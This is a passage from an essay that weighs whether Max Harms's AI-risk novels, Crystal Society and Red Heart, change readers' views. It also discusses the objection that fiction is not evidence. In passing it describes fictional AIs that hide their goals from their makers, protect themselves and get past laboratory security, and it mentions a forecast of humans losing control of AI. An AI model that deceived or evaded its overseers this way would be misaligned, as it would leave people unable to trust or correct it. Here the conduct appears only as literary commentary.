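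In a comment under the essay, one reader told Harms that the trilogy was the main reason they became concerned about AI safety. It had helped them grasp a few concepts, chiefly the difference between quantitative and qualitative intelligence, which is roughly the difference between thinking faster and thinking better. That led them directly to Nick Bostrom's work. Harms replied that it was lovely to find yet another person who had benefited.

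This account is believable, and it is reassuring that the reader went from the novel to arguments that anyone can check. But it was a comment on an essay about the power of fiction, and a reader unmoved by the trilogy would have had no reason to comment there.

The Goodreads reviews are a less flattering sample. None of the 30 shown first for *Crystal Society* mentions a new worry about AI. Several readers came away thinking about themselves instead. Rita Diane kept wondering how her own brain works, and Petar Stoykov, writing in Bulgarian, saw the siblings as a model of how competing parts of a human mind reach a decision. A reviewer named Max felt inspired to become a rich and brilliant philanthropist who steers humanity through adversity, but said science fiction generally has this effect on him.

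Some readers already knew the theory. In a Spanish-language review from March 2017, one reader praised *Crystal Mentality* for its treatment of basic instrumental goals and named Omohundro, so the novel probably didn't introduce that reader to the idea.

A self-report can establish that someone remembers a book as a turning point, but not what would have happened without it. A person who enjoys 500 pages on the motives of an artificial mind might well have found Bostrom the following year anyway. Harms likewise admits that some inborn disposition might explain both his love of *Dune* and his transhumanism.

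The other difficulty is that nobody has counted the readers who were unmoved by the book. Another comment under the essay describes a possible way to start. At a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops, people looked for questions that would divide the room. The first to split it in half was whether they were there because of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. This counted the people who answered no as well as those who answered yes, but everyone in the room had already joined the community. Nobody seems to have asked such a question about *Crystal Society*.

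A proper test would give the novel to a random half of a group of willing readers and a different novel to the rest, then compare their views on AI some months later. The delay is needed because opinions can drift back, as they did after the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The book very probably led at least one person, and most likely several, towards AI safety, but its effect on the typical reader is unknown.

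### Why a story persuades, and why that is a problem

Harms made his general case for fiction in his essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, posted on LessWrong on 3 November 2025. His opening example is Ronald Reagan, who watched the film *WarGames* in 1983, grew worried about hackers and ordered a security review. He learned that the problem was much worse than he had thought, and the first federal directives and laws against malicious hacking followed.

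Harms suggests several reasons why a story can do what a report cannot. A thriller can hold someone's attention for 300 pages in a weekend, and he has met many laypeople who read all of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might go wrong, but would never have finished a technical paper half as long. Readers are also less defensive with fiction, because nobody feels obliged to argue with a character. Finally, a novelist can decide a disputed question within the story, such as whether today's language models ever really want power or only play a role, and explore what follows.

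In *Crystal Society*, Face tells the reader what she wants, while the scientists have to guess. After following her thoughts for a few chapters, readers will find it natural that a helpful machine might be hiding something. But Harms invented those thoughts, so they are not evidence about any real machine.

Yudkowsky had already made this objection in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, which appears on LessWrong's *Fiction (Topic)* page. He was tired of people who heard "artificial intelligence" and began talking about *The Terminator*. He argued that an author picks events because they make a good story, so the events are not evidence of how often such things happen. A vivid film misleads even viewers who don't believe it, because they start from its picture of the future and adjust from there, when they had no reason to start from that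 picture.

Some readers of the trilogy judge real laboratories by its fictional security. In a January 2025 Goodreads review of *Crystal Mentality*, one reader warns that real laboratories use far less security than the robot had to overcome. The laboratories may well be careless, but Harms invented the obstacles in Rome, so they are a poor standard for judging real security.

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, titled a 2010 post *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, a distinction that is useful here. A reader can learn from Face why a machine might protect itself, but whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on her. Similarly, the film Reagan saw raised a question for him, and he got the answer from the security review.

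Harms largely accepts the danger, and writes that nearly everything that makes fiction persuasive works as well for falsehoods as for truths. He advises other authors to point out an open question and let readers think about it before the story answers it. He did this well in *Crystal Society* when Naresh and Myrodyn argue about whether the robot should obey, since neither man is a fool and neither wins easily.

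Another difficulty, according to a commenter on the essay, is that fiction persuades best when it is not openly trying to. The commenter added that bad fiction is excruciating, while bad essays are usually at least readable. Anyone who writes a novel to alert the world to AI risk is likely to produce the kind of lecture that Senzanom complained about.

### *Red Heart*

Harms tried again with *Red Heart*, which came out the day he posted the essay. It is a spy thriller about a secret Chinese government project whose AI, Yunna, is built to be corrigible.

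Harms thought the new novel might appeal to more people than the trilogy had, and he wanted to get over what he calls his allergy to marketing. So in early 2025 he wrote to literary agents, but few were interested. One told him that a white man writing about China would struggle to find a publisher and would probably need a Chinese co-author. The agent also said that, with luck, the book might be in shops in 2027. Harms thought that was far too slow for a novel about AI, so he published it himself, as before. This time he also directed a full-cast audiobook with synthetic voices.

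The new book also addresses a weakness in the old ones that has become clear over time. Harms says that almost no fiction about AI is grounded in current technology. In *Crystal Society*, the scientists write each goal themselves. Harms told 80,000 Hours that developers today train a system until it behaves roughly as they want, and mostly do not know what is driving it. A reader who learned about AI only from the trilogy would think its goals were much more carefully specified than they are.

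Lunt thinks *Red Heart* would make a layperson take AI risk more seriously than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 nonfiction book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. He says the novel avoids things that put people off, such as bioweapons, boiling oceans and intelligence that works like mind control. By that standard the trilogy is a poor choice for a sceptical reader, since it ends with what is left of Earth's oceans boiling away.

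This is one fan's guess. When Lunt wrote, *Red Heart* had a single review on Goodreads, whereas the nonfiction book was a *New York Times* bestseller, and Harms says the ordinary people he knows who read it seemed receptive.

Lunt also admired Harms's fiction while disagreeing with some of his views on AI. He called *Crystal Society* a masterclass in how different kinds of minds behave, and he enjoyed Yunna, who is asked to keep an embarrassing remark from her principal and answers that she will report both the remark and the request. But he doubts that anyone could build her in the next few decades, because he thinks corrigibility is as hard to instill as any other value. He also rejects Harms's forecast that people will lose control of AI in 2028.
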